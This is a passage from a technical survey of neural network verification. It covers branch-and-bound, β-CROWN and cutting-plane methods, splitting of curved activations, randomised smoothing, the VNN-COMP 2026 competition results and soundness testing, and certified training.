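A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. Fixing every ReLU as on or off makes the network's output a linear function of the network's input, and each choice adds a linear condition on that input, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. A linear program can then find the exact maximum violation for that combination of choices, or show that no input produces the combination.

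A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for a counterexample by combining logical search with arithmetic. The logical part fixes ReLUs as on or off, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input fits the choices so far and breaks the property. If none does, the solver can record which choices conflict and avoid that combination later. Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, adapted the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs, and Marabou was developed from it.

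Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choices as numbers. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, each ReLU with an input z between l < 0 and u > 0 gets a switch s, which must be 0 or 1. Its output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces h = 0, and setting s = 1 forces h = z. A solver starts by letting s take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again. The two upper limits on h meet at s = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal the top edge of the triangle. At the input (1, 0) in the small network, each neuron can have s = 0.75 and an output of 1.5. The solver then picks a switch with a fractional value and treats s = 0 and s = 1 as separate cases.

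These methods suit piecewise linear networks because a few choices remove all the nonlinearity. However, they are slow because they rely on general-purpose solvers, which run on ordinary processors and scale poorly to large networks. Most recent verifiers therefore keep the case splitting but compute the bounds differently.

### Branch-and-bound

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe both SMT-based verifiers and those that run bound propagation on graphics processors as forms of branch-and-bound. The algorithm works as follows:

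1. Compute an upper bound on the violation for the whole problem. If it is at or below zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the whole problem is the first open case.
2. Take an open case, choose a neuron that could still be on or off, and split the case in two.
3. Compute an upper bound on the violation in each new case.
4. Close every case whose bound is at or below zero.
5. For each remaining case, run the network on the input where the relaxation has its maximum. If that input breaks the property, stop and report it.
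6. Return to step 2 if any case is open. If none is, the property holds.

An anytime bound can do the work in step 3. A loose bound there leads to more splits but never to a false proof.

The table shows the search for y ≤ 2.5, using the best hull bound in each case.

| Case | Bound on y | Bound on the violation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 3 | 0.5 | split on the sign of x1 + x2 |
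| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | −0.5 | close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3 | 0.5 | split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | −0.5 | close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | −0.5 | close |

When x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the triangle relaxation of the second neuron gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. When x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x1 + x2, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This bound reaches 3 at (1, 1), but the network's actual output there is 2, so (1, 1) is not a counterexample. Splitting this case on the second neuron gives y = x1 + x2 if that neuron is off and y = 2·x1 if it is on. Both are at most 2, so the property holds in all three cases.

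While any case is open, the largest bound among the open cases is an anytime bound on the maximum violation. Every allowed input lies either in a closed case, where the violation is at most zero, or in an open case, where it is at most that case's bound. A user who stops the search early can therefore report this number. To lower it, the verifier has to work on the case with the largest bound, since improving any other case leaves the number unchanged. Even then, a split may not lower the number immediately. In the example, the first split closes half the problem but leaves the bound on y at 3.

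A new case can also get a worse computed bound than its parent, the case it was split from. Bound propagation chooses its lines from the pre-activation bounds, and narrower bounds sometimes lead to a worse choice. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. On five networks, between 96.6% and 99.9% of new cases had a bound at least as good as their parent's. When the new bound is worse, the verifier can keep the parent's, which remains valid for every input in the new case, so the overall bound needn't loosen.

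### Refine or split

For each open case, the verifier can either take more steps on the bound, which reduces the optimisation gap, or split again, which reduces the relaxation gap. If a bound is just above zero and still falling, a few more steps are better than a split, because closing the case avoids all the cases that splitting it would produce.

The verifier in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* automates this decision by comparing rates of progress. It keeps a running average of how much recent splits have improved the bound. It also measures how much a larger number of steps improves the bound on a test case, and divides that gain by how many times longer the steps take. If doubling the steps improves the test bound by 0.04 and takes twice as long, the scaled gain is 0.02. The verifier then keeps the smaller number of steps while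 splits improve the bound by more than 0.02 on average, and switches to the larger number when the average falls below that. Splits tend to improve the bound less as the search gets deeper, so later cases get more steps.

A verifier must also choose how many pre-activation bounds to recompute after each split. Fixing a ReLU in an early layer can narrow the bounds on every later neuron, but recomputing them may take thousands of extra calculations per case. Shi and colleagues update only the bounds on the neuron they split, giving up some tightness to process more cases.

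### Split conditions as dual variables

A split makes one ReLU linear and excludes some inputs. Ordinary bound propagation benefits from the linear ReLU, but its last step still maximises over the whole input set, including the excluded inputs.

For example, the small network satisfies x1 ≤ y. In the case where both neurons are off, y is 0 and the violation is x1, which can be as large as 1 in the input box. However, both neurons are off only if x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding these conditions gives x1 ≤ 0. A verifier that ignores them can't prove this case, and no further split can help because every ReLU is already fixed. (α-CROWN can prove this property without splitting, by setting both lower slopes to 1/2.)

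*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to include these conditions, called β-CROWN. Each one gets a dual variable β ≥ 0. If a neuron with input z is off, then −βz is never negative, so adding it to the violation gives a valid upper bound. If the neuron is on, the method adds βz instead. In the example, β = 1/2 for both neurons gives

x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 0,

which proves the case. With β = 1/4, the bound is 0.5, and with β = 0, it is 1.

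The verifier can tune the β's together with α-CROWN's slopes, without calling a linear programming solver. Every setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time in each case. If the user stops the whole search early, it still serves as a strong incomplete verifier.

To be complete, a verifier must also decide cases where every ReLU is fixed but the bound is still inconclusive. The pseudocode of Ren and colleagues returns "false" when it reaches such a case. This is correct only if the bound is exact, which poorly tuned β's do not guarantee. A safer verifier solves the remaining linear program and runs the network on the solution. If the maximum violation is positive, the solution is a real counterexample.

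### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes points from the relaxation but keeps every point the network can produce. The limit h1 ≤ x2 + 1 from the previous section is a simple example. Mixed-integer solvers use more general cuts, which can combine inputs, outputs and switches from any layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these solvers could quickly solve some hard problems that specialised verifiers ran out of time on, sometimes without splitting.

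GCP-CROWN brings cutting planes into bound propagation. It gives each cut a non-negative dual variable, much as β-CROWN does for a split. A mixed-integer solver with splitting turned off generates the cuts on CPUs while a GPU works through the cases. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds per problem. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

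On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the solver by taking cuts from cases that branch-and-bound has already closed. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose it closes a case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. No counterexample can have both of them off, so the search for one can require

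s1 + s3 ≥ 1.

This cut can tighten bounds anywhere in the search, even in cases that haven't split either neuron. In general, if a closed case has k neurons on and some others off, the cut requires the sum of the "on" neurons' switches minus the sum of the "off" neurons' switches to be at most k − 1.

Unlike an ordinary cut, this one removes things the network can do, but only those that the verifier has already shown to satisfy the property. The computed number may therefore be below the true maximum violation. A number at or below zero still proves the property, because the closed case covers everything the cut removed.

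In the search for y ≤ 2.5, closing the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 gives the cut s1 ≥ 1, so the first neuron must be on. A separate search starting with the second neuron gives s2 ≥ 1. With both cuts, y is 2·x1, and the whole problem has a bound of 2 without further splits. BICCOS looks for combinations of cuts like this by growing several shallow search trees before the main search begins.

It also tries to shorten cuts by dropping neurons that contributed little to the proof, since a cut with fewer neurons rules out more combinations. Dropping a neuron enlarges the case that the cut excludes, so the shorter cut is valid only if this larger case has a proof too.

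Using these cuts alongside splits required a change to GCP-CROWN. A split turns a neuron's switch into a constant, and the original formulas could then give incorrect results. Zhou and colleagues added dual variables for the fixed switches, which also lets all cases share the same list of cuts. BICCOS can generate hundreds of useful cuts during a search. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which were too large for solver-generated cuts, it verified more problems than earlier tools.

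### Choosing the next neuron

The choice of which neuron to split can greatly change the number of cases. A common method, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses these estimates to shortlist splits, then computes bounds for both halves of each one.

Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead, but only near the start of the search, where a poor choice duplicates work in every case below it. In Marabou, their score rewards splits that help on both sides. If a trial split determines the state of a other neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

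ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five on each side scores about 2.3.

In α,β-CROWN, looking ahead reduced the time spent on true properties that needed splitting by an average of 15% to 24% compared with FSB, depending on the network, but it solved only two more of these problems in total. In Marabou, it raised the number solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 but made almost no difference on most of the MNIST networks. The extra computation makes easy problems slower. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

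The trial splits also give new pre-activation bounds. If a neuron's lower bound is at least zero in both halves, the neuron is on throughout the case. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but say it would be unsound in α,β-CROWN, where bounds can get looser after a split. That seems too cautious, because the bounds are valid in each half and the halves cover every input, so the looser of the two is valid for the whole case. Loose bounds would only make the technique less useful.

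Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which neurons to split by examining the input where the bound fails. They give the example of two equally influential ReLUs, one with limits −2 and 18 and the other with limits −4 and 4. If the failing input gives them the values 8 and 0, the triangle overestimates the first by 1 and the second by 2. The second therefore contributes more to the failure, even though the first has the wider range, which would suggest splitting it instead.

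The score multiplies this error by the neuron's influence on the bound. It counts only errors from the upper line, since α-CROWN can already tune the lower one. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, the average number of splits fell from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8. On a wide network, the median fell from 5 to 4, but a few very hard problems raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884. FSB averaged fewer splits than the new method on all four networks tested, although it was slower on the deep one.

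### Choosing the next case, or skipping several

The order in which a verifier visits cases matters most when the property is false, because the search ends at the first counterexample. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every case regardless of order. Oliva (Zhang et al., 2025) therefore starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this likelihood from a case's bound and the number of splits that produced the case, since more splits leave less relaxation error. A variant sometimes explores less promising cases early on, in case these estimates are wrong.

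Oliva was up to 25 times faster than earlier verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on false properties. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on 500 problems, Oliva found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (44 versus 7) but proved fewer properties (284 versus 364).

Ren and colleagues' own method, BMiner, saves time by splitting several ReLUs at once. Bounds nearly always improve with more splits, so BMiner can estimate how many splits a case needs and skip computing the bounds in between. Suppose the violation bound is 1.0 before splitting and 0.8 after two splits. At that rate it reaches zero after ten, so BMiner next computes the bound after ten splits. It then tries fewer or more splits to find the smallest number at which the bound proves the case. The verifier still has to deal with the other half of each split.

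This version of BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. When the estimate overshot, some problems took up to 16.7% longer. A simpler version that tries depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saved only about 4% on most networks.

### Splitting curved functions

A ReLU is linear on both sides of zero, so zero is the natural place to split it. No split makes a curved function such as tanh linear, so the verifier has to choose where to split and may need to split the same neuron many times.

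GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, splits the range of a value that feeds into a nonlinear function. If the value lies between l and u, the split creates two cases, l to p and p to u, for some point p in between. Splitting also works for functions of several inputs, such as products. If the same value feeds several functions, as often happens in LSTMs, one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

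The middle of the range is often a poor place to split. For a ReLU on [−1, 3], splitting at the midpoint, 1, leaves the bend inside the interval [−1, 1]. GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible values of l and u, saves them in a table, and looks up the closest entry during verification. Each model needs only one table, which took between 49 seconds to build for a sigmoid model and 761 seconds for an LSTM. An inaccurate entry can slow verification but can't make a proof false, because the two ranges cover the original one wherever the split falls.

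To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound that each possible split would give. Running full bound propagation for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB reuses the linear bounds on each neuron's value, in terms of the network's input, that the initial verification produced. For each trial split, it updates the lines that the split affects, then substitutes the saved bounds to get a result directly in terms of the input. The generalised version of BaBSR stops before reaching the input and discards the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less precise.

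### What GenBaB achieved

Shi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel and a 300-second time limit. They left out images that CROWN verified immediately and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The table shows how many they verified. "Basic splitting" uses the generalised BaBSR and always splits in the middle. The network sizes give the number of layers and neurons per layer.

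| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Most of GenBaB's improvement over basic splitting came from how it chooses which neuron to split. On the smaller sine network, this alone raised the number of verified instances from 9 to 56, and better splitting points added four more. Splitting points mattered more for GELU, raising the number from 74 to 82 on the smaller network. On the larger GELU network, GenBaB did no better than basic splitting.

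The gains were smaller on MNIST networks with ordinary training. GenBaB increased the number of images verified from 62 to 71 on one sigmoid network but left it at 62 on another, where the attack had failed on 92. Shi and colleagues suggest the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for splitting to help within the time limit. An earlier method reportedly verified 96 images on the second network, four more than the attack results allow, so that figure can't be entirely valid.

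On three LSTMs, splitting verified only two to five more images. The results for vision transformers are much better, but splitting only their ReLUs gives nearly the same numbers. The table also includes the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, whose networks contain ReLUs too. The possible totals exclude problems for which an attack found a counterexample. The first number in each transformer's name is the number of layers, and the second is the number of attention heads per layer.

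| Model | Possible | No splitting | ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| ViT-1-6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| ViT-2-3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| ViT-2-6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| ml4acopf | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

The ability to split curved functions is therefore most valuable for networks that have no ReLUs to split, such as the sine networks.

### When the true violation is close to zero

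Halving a short interval divides the relaxation error of a curved function by about four, but some error remains however many times the verifier splits.

As an example, a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons that each output x². The network's output is the difference between them, which is always 0. On an interval of width w, the chord lies up to w²/4 above the curve. The relaxation allows one neuron to be on the chord and the other on the curve, so its upper bound on the output is w²/4. This bound is 1 for the full range, and halving the intervals divides it by four. The table shows how many equal intervals the verifier needs to prove different upper limits on the output.

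| Property | Intervals needed |
|---|---|
| output ≤ 0.01 | 16 |
| output ≤ 0.001 | 32 |
| output ≤ 0.0001 | 128 |
| output ≤ 0 | no finite number |

The last property is true, but its maximum violation is exactly zero, so the bound approaches the required value without reaching it. This does not happen with a ReLU network because its smallest subproblems have no relaxation error.

For a network with curved functions, splitting can still settle every property whose maximum violation isn't exactly zero, provided the search keeps narrowing all the relevant ranges and takes the split conditions into account. If the maximum violation is negative, the relaxation error eventually becomes smaller than the margin, and the verifier can prove the property in every case. If it is positive, the error eventually becomes smaller than the violation. The input that maximizes the relaxation is then a counterexample,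 which the verifier confirms by running the network on it.

Verification by splitting takes longer the closer the maximum violation is to zero. If several neurons need narrower ranges at the same time, each one can multiply the number of cases. For example, halving the ranges of ten neurons can produce up to 1,024 times as many cases.

A user can set a small tolerance δ > 0 and let the verifier stop when its bound falls to δ. The search then always ends in finite time, with either a proof that no allowed input breaks the property by more than δ or an input that breaks it. If the true maximum violation lies between 0 and δ, either answer is correct.

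## How the methods compare on robustness certificates

The table compares seven families of methods. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

| Method | Activations and specifications | Guarantee | What a timeout leaves | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | almost any activation, linear output conditions | sound, incomplete | seldom times out, since one pass is enough | ignores that neurons share inputs |
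| Bound propagation | any function between two known lines, linear output conditions | sound, incomplete | the best bound so far | one straight line above and one below each neuron |
| Dual bound | almost any activation, linear output conditions, some discrete input sets | sound, incomplete | the best bound so far | relaxes each neuron separately |
| Semidefinite bounds | mostly ReLU, linear or quadratic conditions | sound, incomplete | a valid bound, with some solvers | treats products of neurons as separate unknowns |
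| Branch-and-bound | ReLU and many curved functions | complete for ReLU, nearly so for curved functions | the largest bound among the open cases | the relaxation in cases not yet split |
| SMT and mixed-integer solving | piecewise linear networks | complete | from SMT, a list of excluded cases; from mixed-integer solvers, a bound | none once the solver finishes |
| Randomised smoothing | any classifier, mostly for a fixed label | holds with high probability, for a modified classifier | a smaller certified radius, if the statistics allow for early stopping | uses only how often each label wins |

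### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the network and certifies that classifier instead of the network. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label that leads by a wide margin remains the most common.

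Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the winning label appears with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label under every change of Euclidean length less than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used in GELU. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

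Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius at that confidence is about 0.95. A million copies would raise it only to about 1.09.

The method has very wide scope in the networks it can handle, because it only runs them and never looks inside. Its scope is narrow in other respects. The certificate covers only the label, not, for example, an energy condition, and the basic version measures changes by Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.32 covers a change of only about 1.5/255 in every value at once. The user also has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times per prediction.

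Stopping early requires more care with sampling than with a dual bound. If a user keeps sampling until the radius looks large enough, each check is another chance of overestimating the radius by chance, and the stated confidence no longer holds. The user must either fix the number of samples in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

Researchers usually test their new methods on networks and radii they chose themselves. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, offers a broader comparison. In 2026 it had thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks on its regular track, with six more benchmarks on an extended track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark reached the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

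The organisers ran every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with a GPU or one with more CPU cores. Time limits ranged from seconds to many minutes. For instance, the limit per problem was 20 seconds for sentence classifiers and 480 seconds for traffic-sign networks.

Each tool earned 10 points for every correct answer, with no bonus for speed, and lost 150 for every wrong one. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received scores in proportion, with negative totals counted as zero. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

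Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same scoring for the previous year. They note that participants chose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. Most tools use different settings for different benchmarks, so the results show what experts can get from a tool, and a newcomer may do worse.

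The organisers of the 2026 competition changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance on the whole specification, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the allowed input set, and both could be marked correct. Now the input must lie within the allowed set, with no tolerance. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample against a tool that proved the property.

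The competition gives a verifier that times out a score of zero, whether its violation bound at that point is 0.001 or 100. The scores therefore measure how often verifiers finish and give little information about the quality of their anytime bounds.

### How far bounds get without splitting

The entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much incomplete bounds achieve by themselves. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a minimal baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's bounding lines. If none of these settles the problem, it returns "unknown". The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same bounds but adds branch-and-bound and cutting planes.

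The table shows how many properties each tool proved on nine of the benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | classify malware | 120 | 121 |
| dist_shift | classify sheared handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| safeNLP | classify questions to chatbots | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | tell aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 54 | 139 |
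| ml4acopf | predict power-grid settings | 17 | 62 |
| nn4sys | support databases and video streaming | 26 | 194 |
| YOLO | detect objects | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify photographs | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | classify photographs | 0 | 139 |

SuperSimple gave at least one correct answer on 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, it proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607. With counterexamples the gap was much smaller, at 1,007 against 1,087. So a basic attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, while bounds without splitting give about a third as many proofs. (The safeNLP benchmark supplies most of the counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple found 81% as many as α,β-CROWN and proved 32% as many properties.)

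SuperSimple gave no correct answers on the other eight benchmarks. Some of these were easy, including one on which seven tools solved all 62 problems, so software trouble may explain part of that result.

Network size is a poor guide to whether simple bounds will be enough. SuperSimple proved nearly everything that α,β-CROWN did on the malware classifiers, which have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. It proved only 39% as many properties as α,β-CROWN on the safeNLP networks, which have one hidden layer and about 4,000 parameters. The size of the input set probably matters more. Each safeNLP input set is the smallest box that contains many rewordings of the same sentence, which can leave wide ranges for the neurons. The ACAS Xu properties also cover large regions, but those networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input box into small pieces.

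SuperSimple's zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate the share of all test images it could prove robust. The α,β-CROWN team built both benchmarks and, to make them harder, left out images that basic CROWN could prove robust. Basic CROWN is one of SuperSimple's two bounding methods, so SuperSimple was scored only on images where that method had already failed.

Hardware may also have affected these scores. SuperSimple ran on CPU cores, while α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved some properties in less than a second, which suggests that they needed little or no splitting. SuperSimple may have run out of time on properties like these.

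The choice of benchmarks probably doesn't explain α,β-CROWN's first place, though it could also have favoured the tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks on the regular track, but other teams had voted for those seven, and α,β-CROWN also did well on the rest.

### The transformer results

The vision transformer benchmark contains 200 CIFAR-10 properties for two small transformers, with a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel and a time limit of 100 seconds per property. According to the official results, the tool ACT proved all 200, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

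ACT's result warrants caution. It took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each problem, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN couldn't finish in 100 seconds. On other image classifiers, it proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, with 35 against 127 on CIFAR-100 and 2 against 25 on the CORA benchmark. On dist_shift, it proved all 64 true properties but gave wrong answers on seven of the eight false ones.

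The α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples from the competition benchmark, along with those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" to everything without computing anything would probably have received the same score.

It is safer to leave ACT's row out when judging what verifiers can do on transformers, although none of this shows that its answers are wrong. The best remaining tool proved 123 of 200 properties, on networks with only two or three layers and with batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. The share would probably be higher on a random sample of images, because the benchmark leaves out the cases that are easy for CROWN.

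Leaving out ACT would also raise the other tools' scores on this benchmark, because scores depend on the best result. The top two would stay in the same order.

### Binarised networks

No tool proved any of the 45 properties in the benchmark of binarised traffic-sign networks, in which most weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, so at most nine can be true.

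The activation function probably makes the remaining nine harder. It outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input may have either sign, the convex hull of this jump allows any output from −1 to 1 at zero. Tighter pre-activation bounds reduce the largest error for ReLU, but for a jump they leave it unchanged until they rule out one sign. A network with many neurons whose input sign is unknown therefore needs a great many splits.

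### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck came second with a score of 2,278.6, close behind α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer solving, tuned ReLU slopes and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

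Vibecheck gave no wrong answers on the regular track. It solved as many problems as α,β-CROWN on about half of the benchmarks there, and one more problem on TinyImageNet. It solved fewer on the transformers and on the traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh but ran without a graphics processor.

This result suggests that the known techniques are now fairly easy to reimplement. It doesn't show that AI-written verifiers are sound in general, since the competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

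### Wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer on the regular track:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because a user can easily detect them. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

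All 14 of SuperSimple's errors came from SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. Each network in the benchmark encodes a random logical formula, and a valid counterexample must set every input to 0 or 1. The 14 properties are all false, but the published counts don't show which kind of error SuperSimple made. Its attack may have stopped at values close to 0 or 1 without reaching them.

Wrong answers can determine a tool's rank. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on all 94 problems it got wrong, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

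Even with the penalty, guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs. On an image-generation benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, but two wrong answers there left it with a score of zero.

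When the competition marks a "proved" result as correct, it means that nobody found a counterexample. To trust the result as a proof, a user also has to know how the tool works.

### Testing soundness with hidden counterexamples

Ordinary benchmarks are bad at exposing false proofs because their hard problems usually have no known answer. If one tool reports "proved" and all the others time out, there is no other result to check it against. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have known counterexamples that standard attacks miss, so any "proved" on these problems is a mistake. The benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

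The 2026 competition used a version with 60 properties, some of them true. The table shows the results of five tools.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, although it did nearly as well as the best tool on other problems. Because SuperSimple's bounds were sound, it returned "unknown" instead of treating the failed attack as proof of robustness. Vibecheck ranked above α,β-CROWN because α,β-CROWN lost as many points for a single wrong answer as it gained for 15 correct ones.

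The test uses only fairly small ReLU networks, so it can't reveal mistakes in the bounds for other functions, such as GELU or softmax. It also depends on verifiers' attacks failing to find the counterexamples, because a verifier that finds them will answer correctly before its bounds are tested. *SoundnessBench* therefore recommends retraining the networks against new attacks as they appear.

### Training networks to be verifiable

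Changing the network can raise certified accuracy more than changing the verifier. Certified accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly.

One way to raise certified accuracy is to train a second network to predict the dual variables from the classifier's activations and the correct label, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2019. The training objective combines the resulting bound on the violation with the ordinary classification loss, with an adjustable weight to balance them. Both networks learn to lower the bound, the second network by predicting better dual variables and the classifier by becoming more robust. Predicting the dual variables avoids a separate search for them at every training step.

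On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the share of images without a robustness proof fell from 45.92% with interval training to 41.52%, for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The improvement was larger than on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Even so, *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* reports that interval training could match the best methods of the time when carefully tuned.

Training with interval bounds works well despite their looseness because the weights adapt to whatever bound appears in the training objective. Training can therefore produce a network whose interval bounds are fairly tight. This lowers standard accuracy, since it also rules out many accurate networks that are robust but have loose interval bounds.

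De Palma and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP in 2024 to reduce this drawback. It minimises a weighted average of two losses. One is the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, which underestimates the true worst-case loss, and the other is computed from interval bounds and overestimates it. After training, a stronger verifier such as α,β-CROWN provides the certificates, so the network's interval bounds don't have to be tight enough to prove robustness on their own.

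Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained this way. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
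| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Run one after another, those checks alone would take nearly 35 days.

At the small CIFAR-10 radius, the unfinished checks make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. The regular network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every image with an unfinished check turned out to be robust, it would reach 72.62% and the wide network 74.61%. A faster verifier could therefore reverse the order.

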